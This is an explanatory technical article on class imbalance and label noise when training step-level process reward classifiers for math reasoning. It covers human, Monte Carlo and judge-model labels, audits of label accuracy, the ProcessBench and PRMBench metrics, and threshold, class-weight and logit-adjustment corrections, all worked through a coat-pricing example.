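# Class imbalance and noisy labels in training step-level reward classifiers

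## How step classifiers are trained and scored

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a worked solution, usually one written by a language model. Developers use the scores to select the highest-scoring of N sampled solutions (Best-of-N), or as the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. The PRMs discussed here are step classifiers, which estimate the probability that each step is correct. Most of the training data comes from mathematics, because a program can check the answers to the problems.

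A step classifier learns from solutions in which each step is labeled. This training data tends to have far more correct steps than wrong ones (class imbalance) and many mistaken labels (label noise). Many step classifiers accept flawed steps as correct. How much class imbalance and label noise explain these errors depends on what the labels mean and how researchers count the classifier's mistakes.

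A small problem will do for illustration. A coat costs 80 euros. The shop takes off 25% and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. What does the customer pay? The right answer is 66 euros. A language model writes:

1. The discount is 25% of 80, which is 20 euros.
2. The reduced price is 80 − 20 = 60 euros.
3. The tax is 10% of 80, which is 8 euros.
4. The total is 60 + 8 = 68 euros.
5. The customer pays 68 euros.

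Step 3 is wrong because it applies the tax to the old price. Step 4 is harder to judge because its addition is correct but one of the numbers it adds is wrong. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the correctness of such later steps ambiguous, so their benchmark only tests whether a model can locate the first error.

### Input, output and loss

The classifier is normally a language model adapted to score the steps of a solution. It reads the problem and the solution, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 after the last token (word fragment) of each step. The score for step 3 depends on the problem and steps 1 to 3. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trains the model to predict the label as if it were the next token, so an ordinary language-model training pipeline works. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical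 Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the layer that predicts the next token with two linear layers that output a single number.

Training usually minimises the binary cross-entropy. For a solution with $K$ labelled steps, where $y_i$ is the label of step $i$ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and $r_i$ is the classifier's score, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\right].$$

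This is the loss from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), with the minus sign that the printed version leaves out. Suppose the classifier gives the first three steps of the coat solution scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and the labels are 1, 1 and 0. The three terms are 0.05, 0.11 and 1.61, so the wrong step, which the classifier scored too high, accounts for most of the loss on this solution. But each labelled step contributes one term, so in a dataset where most steps are correct, most of the terms shrink when scores go up.

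A step counts as correct if its score is above a threshold. One half is the obvious threshold, but not always the best. When Lightman and colleagues used their large classifier to label data for smaller ones, they treated a step as wrong if the classifier gave the "negative" label a probability above 20%, because they had noticed that it was slightly biased towards positive labels. They score a whole solution by multiplying its step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues use the lowest step score instead.

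### Three sources of labels

Large-scale human labelling dates to 2023, when Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K. The dataset contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Annotators marked steps as positive, neutral or negative. The labelling instructions defined a neutral step as one that is correct and reasonable but does not move the solution forward. In the coat problem, "the price is in euros" would be neutral. The researchers then counted neutral steps as positive. In the main phase, annotators stopped at the first negative step, so the coat solution would have received two positive labels, one negative label and no labels for steps 4 and 5.

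Because labelling stops at the first wrong step, a solution that goes wrong at its tenth step contributes nine acceptable steps and one wrong one. Lightman and colleagues deliberately showed annotators solutions with wrong answers that their current classifier rated highly. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, but 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

Human labels also contain errors. Lightman and colleagues admitted only annotators who agreed with them on at least 75% of a set of screening questions, and they kept checking the annotators' work, removing those whose quality fell. The 75% threshold was a minimum for admission, not a measured error rate, so Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, read too much into it when they infer that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong.

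Monte Carlo labels do away with the annotator. Wang and colleagues introduced them for step classifiers, also in 2023, in a dataset of around 440,000 solutions. They cut a solution off after step $i$ and have a language model, the completer, finish it several times, eight in their case. They then compare each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds:

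$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*), \qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for some } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels for convenience, because they could use two special tokens to represent "has potential" and "no potential". Cross-entropy can also be used with soft labels directly, but Zhang and colleagues, who tried both kinds of label, trained on the soft ones using the squared error between score and label.

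A judge label comes from a language model that checks the step directly, without needing a continuation. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to verify every step of 860,000 solutions. If the judge misses a mistake, the faulty step enters the training data labeled as correct.

Here is how the three sources might label the coat solution. The counts are invented, but nothing about them is unusual.

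| Step | Annotator | Continuations that reach 66 | Soft label | Hard label | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discount is 20 | positive | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| 2. Reduced price is 60 | positive | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | correct |
| 3. Tax is 8 | negative | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | wrong |
| 4. Total is 68 | no label | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | no label |

The annotator and the judge put the first error at step 3. Under the hard Monte Carlo labels, the first error is at step 4, because one continuation still reached 66. Zhang and colleagues drop every step after the first label of 0, so step 5 would not be used for training.

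### What Monte Carlo sampling measures

A continuation can reach the right answer from a wrong step if the completer ignores the 8 euros and recalculates the tax from the reduced price, or if it makes a second mistake that happens to cancel the first. Step 3 is still wrong, so its hard label of 1 is an overestimated label. Conversely, a correct step early in a hard problem can get an underestimated label of 0 because the completer is too weak to finish the problem.

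These mistakes follow from what the method measures. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", and they say themselves that the definition brings in some noise. Write $v$ for the probability that the completer reaches the right answer from a given point. The soft label estimates $v$. With eight independent continuations, the hard label is 1 with probability

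$$1-(1-v)^8.$$

If the completer reaches the correct answer from a wrong step one time in ten, the step still has a 57% chance of a hard label of 1. If it reaches the correct answer from a correct step one time in five, that step has a 17% chance of a hard label of 0. A different completer would change both percentages, even though the steps would be the same.

Zhang and colleagues describe the distinction in reinforcement learning terms. A value model predicts how likely the solver is to succeed from the current point, whereas a PRM should judge whether the step just taken is correct. A classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels therefore learns to be a value model. Pisano and Navigli make the same criticism of the Math-Shepherd data, which they say "evaluates utility rather than intrinsic correctness". The distinction also affects how to score whole solutions. Multiplying step scores makes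 sense if each is the probability that one step is correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that it makes little sense for Monte Carlo scores, because each score already reflects the chance of reaching the correct final answer and the scores depend on one another.

Sampling more continuations brings the soft label closer to $v$, but $v$ is still not the same as correctness. It can also make hard labels less accurate, because each extra continuation is another chance to reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Wang and colleagues found that their hard labels became less accurate beyond four continuations, and they suspected this was the cause. Audits have since measured how often the labels are wrong, and training experiments have compared classifiers trained on labels from different sources.

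### Why overall accuracy misleads

Take "correct" as the positive class. A classifier can then do four things with a step: accept a correct one (a true positive), reject a correct one (a false negative), accept a wrong one (a false positive) or reject a wrong one (a true negative). A table of the four counts is a confusion matrix, and two rates summarise the mistakes in it:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{wrong steps accepted}}{\text{all wrong steps}}, \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{\text{correct steps rejected}}{\text{all correct steps}}.$$

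The false positive rate (FPR) is the relevant metric for a classifier that lets flawed steps through. A test set of 1,000 steps, 850 of them correct, can be used to compare a classifier that accepts every step with one that rejects steps it classifies as flawed.

| | Accepts everything | Looks for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps accepted | 850 | 748 |
| Correct steps rejected | 0 | 102 |
| Wrong steps accepted | 150 | 60 |
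| Wrong steps rejected | 0 | 90 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| FPR | 100% | 40% |
| FNR | 0% | 12% |

The classifier that accepts every step has the highest accuracy, but it is useless because it never flags an error. Its 85% is the share of correct steps in the test. These numbers are made up, but the proportion is realistic. In PRMBench, described below, the average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so accepting every step would be right about 84% of the time.

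### ProcessBench and PRMBench

Both main benchmarks avoid this trap, in different ways. ProcessBench consists of 3,400 solutions from twelve open-source language models. The problems range from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH), and at least three human experts had to agree on where the first error was. The model under test must give the position of that error, or −1 if there is none. The benchmark numbers steps from 0, so the correct answer for the coat solution is 2. A step classifier's answer is the first step whose score falls below the threshold.

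Zheng and colleagues then compute two accuracies. The error accuracy, $A_e$, is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names the exact position. The accuracy on correct solutions, $A_c$, is the share of flawless solutions in which it rejects nothing. The ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F1 = \frac{2 A_e A_c}{A_e + A_c}.$$

A classifier that accepts everything has $A_e = 0$, and so its F1 is 0 as well.

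A low $A_e$ does not necessarily mean a high FPR, because the classifier must accept every step before the first error as well as reject the error itself. Suppose the classifier above that looks for errors makes mistakes independently from step to step. To get the coat solution right, it must accept steps 1 and 2 and then reject step 3, which happens with probability 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.60, or 46%. It raises a false alarm at step 1 or 2 in 23% of cases and lets step 3 through in the remaining 31%. It therefore fails 54% of the time, although its FPR is only 40%. In general, $1 - A_e$ is an upper limit on the FPR for first errors, not an estimate of it.

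Skywork-PRM-7B, an open-source classifier, found the exact first error in only 17.9% of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions. It also passed only 31.9% of the flawless solutions, so it rejected at least one correct step in about two thirds of them. Many of its failures on flawed solutions are therefore likely to be false alarms on steps before the first error, rather than missed errors. The threshold explains some of the false alarms. Skywork's models output scores, not decisions, and Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K. With a threshold chosen on OlympiadBench, the model passed 48.1% of the flawless solutions, but its accuracy at finding the first error rose only to 18.9%.

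PRMBench asks for a verdict on every step. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them so that they contained particular kinds of error. The result is 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Each model's own threshold turns its scores into decisions, and the summary figure, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores:

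$$\text{PRMScore} = w_1 \, F1_{\text{neg}} + w_2 \, F1.$$

Here $F1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall on correct steps, and $F1_{\text{neg}}$ is the same quantity for wrong steps. Song and colleagues chose the weights to separate models as widely as possible. In the 1,000-step test, the classifier that accepts everything has an $F1$ of 92% and an $F1_{\text{neg}}$ of 0. The classifier that looks for errors has an $F1$ of 90% and an $F1_{\text{neg}}$ of 53%. With equal weights, the two classifiers would score about 46 and 71.

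PRMBench scores every step separately, so the FPR is one minus the accuracy on negative steps. However, its definition of a faulty step is broader than ProcessBench's. Two of its nine categories test for redundant or circular steps, which may contain no mistake. A correct step that adds nothing is close to PRM800K's neutral label, and a classifier trained on PRM800K with neutral counted as positive has learned to accept such steps. A high FPR on those two categories may therefore reflect a difference in definitions more than a failure to notice errors.

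## What audits of training labels show

### How far correct steps outnumber wrong ones

In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted the labels in PRM800K and in two datasets they built from text and image problems. MC-300K has about 300,000 solutions with ordinary Monte Carlo labels. Athena-5K has about 5,000 solutions and includes only steps that received the same label from a weak completer and a strong one.

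| Dataset | Source of labels | Correct | Neutral | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Human annotators | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| MC-300K | Monte Carlo | 81% | – | 19% |
| Athena-5K | Monte Carlo, two completers in agreement | 79% | – | 21% |

If neutral steps are counted as correct, PRM800K has about seven correct steps for every wrong one. In the two Monte Carlo datasets, the ratio is about four to one.

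The usual figure for PRM800K, 73.1% correct steps, makes the class imbalance look milder than it is. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the 14.2% of solutions that end correctly. Most of the other 26.9% of steps must be neutral rather than wrong. PRM800K has between ten and eleven labels per solution, and in the main phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, annotators stopped at the first negative one. Negative labels can therefore make up at most about a tenth of the total in that phase.

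On this reading, the two counts nearly match, because 12% neutral and 12% wrong add up to 24%. The remaining three-point difference may come from filtering, because Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels and discarded about a quarter of them before training.

Step labels are more imbalanced than solution labels because one wrong step makes a solution flawed. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are correct is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. So about 40% of solutions are flawed, but only 5% of steps are wrong.

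Collecting only flawed solutions does not remove the imbalance. In the same example, if annotators stop at the first error, a flawed solution gets five labels on average and only one is negative, so about 80% of the labels are still "correct". The imbalance is greater in PRM800K because annotators typically labelled about ten steps before they stopped.

Agrawal and colleagues give the same explanation and add that correct solutions are easier to collect. This second reason does not fit PRM800K, where most solutions have wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues accepted the resulting imbalance because small-scale experiments suggested that choosing convincing wrong solutions improved the classifier.

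The way developers collect the data can reverse the pattern. In a small first phase of PRM800K, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly but only 58.6% of the steps were correct. Annotators labelled several alternatives for each step and then continued from a good one, so the rejected alternatives added wrong and neutral labels without affecting whether the solution ended correctly. Most steps written by GPT-3.5 were correct, so *PSPO* (2024) added steps from other models, such as Abel-7b, to get more negative labels and balance the data.

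The division into steps also affects the balance of labels. If the first two lines of the coat solution were a single step, an annotator would give the solution one positive label instead of two, but still one negative label.

Less is known about other subjects. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled steps in answers to medical exam questions by whether they contained a factual error, and they also describe the labels as imbalanced. One detector they tested on answers by Llama 3.1 8B caught 97.6% of the wrong steps, but only 29.6% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Both figures can hold only if at most about 30% of all the steps were wrong, which suggests that correct steps outnumbered wrong ones by at least two to one.

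In Monte Carlo datasets, the share of steps labeled correct depends on the completer as well as on the solutions. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, as the strong completer, more than 98% of steps were labeled correct. They attributed this to the model's ability to notice and repair mistakes. A stronger completer can therefore worsen the imbalance by adding overestimated labels, which move wrong steps into the majority class. Underestimated labels, which mark correct steps as wrong, have the opposite effect, so the true share of wrong steps in MC-300K could be above or below 19%.

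### Where Monte Carlo labels go wrong

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in ProcessBench to see which steps get the wrong label. It used four completers, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B. Each completer wrote eight continuations from each step of the benchmark's 3,400 solutions, and *SCAN* turned the results into hard labels.

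Monte Carlo estimation places the first error at the first step with no successes. The label is underestimated if that step comes before the error the experts marked, and overestimated if it comes after, as in the coat example.

Ding and colleagues wanted to know how these mistakes relate to the completer's ability. They had each completer answer every question 16 times from scratch and recorded the share of right answers:

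$$SC(q) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*).$$

They call this share self-confidence. The name is misleading because the share is a success rate, not a measure of how sure the model is, and computing it requires the right answer.

Underestimated labels occur mostly on questions with low self-confidence, meaning those the completer rarely solves from the beginning. The completer will often fail on these questions even when it starts from a correct first step, so a label of 0 is weak evidence that the step is wrong.

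Overestimated labels follow a different pattern, which varies with the model. For the more capable Qwen model, they are concentrated on questions on which the model has high self-confidence and can recover from a mistake. For the Llama model, they are spread more evenly.

Accurate labels also occur mainly on questions with high self-confidence, where a smaller proportion of labels are noisy overall. This is compatible with the result for Qwen. The questions it solves easily account for most of its overestimated labels, but they also produce so many accurate labels that a label from one of them is more likely to be right than one from other questions.

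Some solutions in which Monte Carlo sampling finds no error do contain one, but the share is also much lower when self-confidence is at least 0.75. Ding and colleagues conclude that these high-confidence solutions are better suited to training. However, questions with high self-confidence are also easier, and the ProcessBench annotations show that easy questions produce fewer right answers with hidden mistakes. The lower share may therefore reflect easier questions rather than more reliable labels, and the audit does not separate the two explanations. The difference may not matter for choosing training data, but a dataset filtered in this way will contain fewer hard problems.

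Finally, Ding and colleagues looked at solutions with high self-confidence in which sampling detected an error but put it at the wrong step. Most estimates were close to the correct step, and they were more often late than early. When an estimate is late, the step that contains the mistake enters the training data as a positive example, and the negative label goes to a later step that may only carry the mistake forward, like the addition in step 4 of the coat solution.

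These patterns are more useful than the noise rates would be. ProcessBench has equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers by design, and many of its problems are olympiad-level. A training set built from other problems would have a different mix of overestimated and underestimated labels, even with the same completer.

### How accurate Monte Carlo labels are overall

Two audits have compared uncorrected Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, tested hard labels from seven completers on part of the PRM800K test set. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested four completers on 50 randomly chosen problems, with eight continuations per step.

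| Audit | Completer | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.2% |
| | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 80.1% |
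| | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 83.4% |
| | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 84.7% |

The second audit looks much more favourable, but step accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the steps were correct. If the 50 problems had the same mix of labels as PRM800K as a whole, labelling every step "correct" would score 88% with neutral steps counted as correct, higher than all four completers. With neutral steps counted as wrong, it would score 76%, slightly below the weakest completer.

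For the first audit, Xie and colleagues also report an F1 score for each completer, ranging from 0.521 to 0.698, which makes it possible to estimate the class balance. Accuracy and F1 together determine the shares of true positives and true negatives. If all seven completers labelled the same steps, and F1 refers to one of the two classes, then each class must make up roughly 40% to 60% of the steps. Always choosing the more common label would then be right about 50% to 60% of the time. The Monte Carlo labels are more accurate than that, but not by a wide margin.

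The different mix of correct and wrong steps may also explain why larger completers are more accurate in only one of the audits. A stronger completer makes fewer mistakes on correct steps and more on wrong ones, so its accuracy rises when most steps are correct. On a balanced sample, the two effects can cancel out, and in the results of Xie and colleagues the 32B model is less accurate than a 1.5B mathematics model. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the audits also used different model families. Xie and colleagues found that the labels deviated from human judgement regardless of the completer's ability or the number of continuations sampled.

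*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 450 Monte Carlo labels on 150 software-testing examples, in which the researchers corrected 46 labels (10.2%). Their labelling rule was stricter than "at least one success". At least half of a first step's continuations had to succeed, and most later steps had to meet a threshold for their success rate relative to that of the preceding steps. The stricter rule may explain the low error rate, but so may the different task or the method of inspection. The inspectors were correcting existing labels, and people who start from a proposed label may leave more mistakes in place than people who label the steps from scratch.

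Comparing two automatic sources of labels can also reveal errors without any human labels. Zhang and colleagues had both Monte Carlo and judge labels for 860,000 solutions, and the two agreed on the first error in only about 40% of them. If both are meant to mark the first incorrect step, at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least about 60%. In a larger set of 3 million solutions, they agreed on about half, so the sum there is at least about 50%.

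These percentages are for whole solutions, where one misplaced error counts as a failure, so they are not comparable with accuracy on individual steps. They are also only a lower limit, because the comparison misses any flawed step that both the completer and the judge accept.

### Right answers reached by flawed steps

Monte Carlo labelling assumes that a right final answer is evidence of sound steps. ProcessBench tests this assumption directly, since half of the solutions its annotators checked had right answers. Zheng and colleagues report that, of these, 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH had at least one wrong step. The rate rose with problem difficulty for every model that had written the solutions, and no model had a notably higher rate than the others.

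Zhang and colleagues found the same trend when they sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and manually annotated a random selection of those with correct answers. This second check is closer to how they produced their training data, because they used models from the same family to write both the training solutions and the continuations.

Flawed solutions with right answers produce noisy labels. If developers label every step as correct because the final answer is right, they mislabel the wrong steps. Sampling continuations may not prevent this, because the completer can follow the original solution's route to the right answer. The continuation may also contain new mistakes, and nobody checks its steps.

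Mislabeled steps can be a small share of all labels and still include every step that the classifier needs to learn to reject. Solutions to Omni-MATH problems have about eight steps on average, so if half of the solutions contain an error, the first errors make up only about 6% of the steps. A rule that labels steps by the final answer would mark all of these first errors as correct.

Some of the flaws may be omissions rather than false statements, because the ProcessBench guidelines count a missing condition or justification as an error. Olympiad problems give a solver more opportunity to state something true without proving it, and a completer can reasonably continue from such a step. The share of right-answer Omni-MATH solutions that contain a false step is therefore probably lower than 51.8%, but the annotators did not record error types, so the size of the difference is unknown.

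### Judges as labellers

Labels from a judge model don't rely on final answers, but the judge has to detect the mistake. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 2024 model, as the judge. They also report ProcessBench results for it and for two models trained for extended reasoning, QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's o1-mini. Each cell gives the accuracy on flawed solutions, then on flawless ones.

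| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8% / 96.9% | 46.3% / 93.1% | 38.7% / 92.6% | 36.6% / 90.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% / 95.3% | 78.1% / 79.3% | 61.4% / 54.6% | 55.7% / 68.0% |
| o1-mini | 88.9% / 97.9% | 83.5% / 95.1% | 80.2% / 95.6% | 74.8% / 91.7% |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 91% to 97% of the flawless solutions but located only 37% to 63% of the errors. False alarms on earlier, correct steps can explain few of these failures. On Omni-MATH, the judge wrongly flagged a step in 9.1% of the flawless solutions. If false alarms are no more common before the first error of a flawed solution, the judge must have accepted the first wrong step in at least 54% of the flawed solutions. The same calculation gives at least 34% on GSM8K.

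When this judge mislabels a step, it therefore usually marks an incorrect step as correct. A strong completer tends to make the same kind of mistake, and both make the most mistakes on hard problems. The ProcessBench rates do not apply exactly to the training data, which has different problems and solutions, but they show that a judge can look reliable on correct steps and still miss about half of the errors.

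The results for o1-mini show that a better judge than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was available even in 2024. QwQ-32B-Preview found many more errors than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct but rejected almost half of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions. Using QwQ-32B-Preview as the judge instead would give fewer overestimated labels but many more underestimated ones.

Small audits in other fields give roughly similar error rates. *VersaPRM* (2025) describes a dataset covering several academic subjects, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge. The researchers drew 30 questions at random and checked three solutions for each, one that the judge had passed and two in which it had found an error. From these 90 solutions, they estimated that about 75% of the dataset was correctly labelled, which they called comparable to PRM800K. That comparison is hard to assess because the 75% in the PRM800K paper is only an admission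 threshold. The VersaPRM estimate also refers to whole solutions. The share of correct step labels is likely to be higher, because a solution with its first error marked in the wrong place can still have mostly correct labels.

The most recent audit of a judge, in *PRO-Step* (2026), concerns systems that answer questions by searching for documents. QwQ-32B labelled the steps, and the researchers then labelled 50 of the same solutions by the same criteria. They agreed with the judge on 84% of the steps. In a further check by a frontier model, agreement depended heavily on the type of step. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for search steps and only 0.12 for reasoning steps.

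PRO-Step attributes the low agreement on reasoning steps to the subjective question the judge had to answer, which was whether a passage of reasoning adds "new useful information". The judge did much better on steps with a checkable result. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the estimate for them is less certain. Even so, overall agreement can be 84% while agreement on reasoning steps, the type that matters most in mathematics, is near chance.

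### Human labels as the yardstick

Most of these audits count a label as wrong when it differs from a human label, but people also disagree about where a solution goes wrong. ProcessBench used annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, and Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions after they hesitated over problems they could not solve. The researchers discarded a solution if no three annotators agreed after five had labeled it, and the overall discard rate was about 30%.

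The first three annotators often disagreed even on the solutions that remained. They were unanimous on 66.7% of flawed solutions in GSM8K and 47.8% in Omni-MATH, compared with 95.9% and 80.1% of flawless ones. People, like judges, agree more easily that a solution is correct than on where a mistake is.

The final labels in ProcessBench are likely to be more reliable than one person's verdict, because three experts support each one. But the filtering removes solutions on which experts could not agree, which include many of the hardest cases to judge. Training sets contain such solutions too, and audits on this benchmark cannot measure how completers and judges label them. If "error" has a definite meaning for these solutions, the error rates may well be higher.

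*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, has a similar limitation. Two language models annotated each solution. Where they agreed, two people independently reviewed a sample and agreed with each other on more than 95% of error positions. The researchers take this as a sign that agreement between the models is reliable. The high rate also reflects how the sample was selected, because solutions on which two models agree are likely to be easier for people as well. The researchers sent cases of minor disagreement to two or three people and discarded those on which all three differed.

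PRM800K is less protected against individual mistakes. Its annotators saw the right final answer but no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them towards one method. Human error could therefore explain some of the disagreement between Monte Carlo labels and PRM800K. But Xie and colleagues measured accuracies of 61% to 67%, and human error would have to be very common to explain most of that gap.

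Differences in how labeling schemes define a negative step are harder to resolve by adding annotators. The PRM800K instructions require a step to be correct, appropriate and reasonable, with only easily verified computations. Any other step is negative, so a true statement that skips too much work can get the same label as a false one. In *PSPO*, a step that is irrelevant to the question is negative even if nothing in it is false. ProcessBench labels mark the first error, and missing justifications count as errors. By contrast, a Monte Carlo label depends only on whether the completer can still reach the answer. A label can therefore be wrong under one of these schemes and correct under another.

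## What the mathematics of imbalance and label noise predicts

The 1,000 steps that served earlier as a test set, 850 correct and 150 wrong, can also serve as training data. Suppose first that all the labels are right. Some correct steps and some wrong ones will still look alike to the classifier. If a share $q$ of the steps with a certain appearance are correct, and the classifier gives them all the score $r$, its average cross-entropy on them is

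$$-q\log r-(1-q)\log(1-r).$$

This is lowest when $r=q$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score is therefore the probability that a step that looks like that is correct in the training data. That probability depends partly on how many wrong steps the data contains.

### How imbalance moves the threshold

Bayes' rule separates the class balance from the evidence in the step itself. Writing $x$ for everything the classifier reads,

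$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{850}{150}\times\frac{p(x\mid\text{correct})}{p(x\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

The first factor, the prior odds, is 5.7 to 1. A step scores below 0.5 only if its appearance is more than 5.7 times as common among wrong steps as among correct ones. If its appearance is four times as common among wrong steps, the step still scores 0.59 and the classifier accepts it.

This decision minimizes mistakes on data with the same mix of correct and wrong steps, but it is a bad one if accepting a wrong step does more harm than rejecting a correct one, or if wrong steps are more common in use than in training.

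The earlier error-detecting classifier, with an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 12%, illustrates the size of the effect. If the logarithm of its evidence is normally distributed in each class, with the same spread, those two rates determine its FPR and FNR at every other threshold.

| Threshold on the score | Evidence of error needed | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
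| 0.50 | 5.7 to 1 | 104 (69%) | 23 (3%) | 87.3% |
| 0.75 | 1.9 to 1 | 60 (40%) | 102 (12%) | 83.8% |
| 0.85 | 1 to 1 | 36 (24%) | 202 (24%) | 76.2% |

All three rows describe the same classifier, with the same ability to tell correct steps from wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.5 it has the highest accuracy but lets through more than two thirds of the errors. Lightman and colleagues rejected a step once the probability of "negative" passed 20%, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.8.

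*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studies problems with images, has a larger gap between training and test data. In its Monte Carlo training set, only 3.57% of steps are labelled wrong, so the prior odds of a correct label are 27 to 1. Its human-labelled benchmark has 16,585 correct steps and 7,691 wrong ones, or 2.2 to 1. If the scores were accurate probabilities of correctness for the training data, and the classes differed only in their proportions, a threshold of about 0.93 would make the fewest mistakes on the benchmark.

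Li and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the threshold with the best F1 on held-out data. That is a sensible way to compare classifiers, but the results then don't show most of the harm that imbalance does at a threshold of 0.5. A developer who uses 0.5 without checking may get a much higher FPR than the published results suggest.

### Class weights and logit adjustment

Class weights change the boundary during training. If each wrong step counts $w$ times in the loss, the loss becomes

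$$-\sum_i\left[\,y_i\log r_i+w\,(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right],$$

and the best score for steps with probability $q$ satisfies

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{1}{w}\times\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A weight of $w=5.7$ cancels the prior odds. The score reaches 0.5 when $q$ is 0.85, so the classifier makes the decisions in the bottom row of the table. Showing the classifier each wrong step 5.7 times as often has the same effect on the average loss.

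Logit adjustment does the same by adding or subtracting a constant. A logit is the number that a classifier outputs for a class before the softmax function turns its outputs into probabilities. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, proposed correcting the logits for class frequency, either after training or inside the loss. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) writes out both versions. If $f_y$ is the logit of class $y$ and $\pi_y$ is the share of that class in the training data, the version applied after training picks the class with the highest

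$$f_y-\tau\log\pi_y,$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. With two classes and $\tau=1$, the lead of "correct" over "wrong" shrinks by $\log(850/150)$, or 1.73, which turns a score of 0.85 into 0.5. The version inside the loss trains on $f_y+\tau\log\pi_y$ instead. The added term accounts for the class frequencies, so the network only has to learn the evidence, and the developer drops the term when using the classifier.

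*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the correction from Bayes' rule, as above. The derivation assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this assumption for rare classes, because a small sample may not represent them well. For step classifiers, the assumption fails if the training errors are mostly arithmetic slips by a weak model and the classifier is later used on subtle errors by a strong one. The constant corrects for the number of wrong steps, but it can't help the classifier recognise a kind of error that was missing from the training data.

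Using two full corrections at once overcorrects for class imbalance. If a developer balances the sampling and also subtracts 1.73 from the logit, the classifier will accept a step only if the evidence that it is correct exceeds 5.7 to 1. Under the same normal assumption, it would accept only 3% of wrong steps but reject 69% of correct ones.

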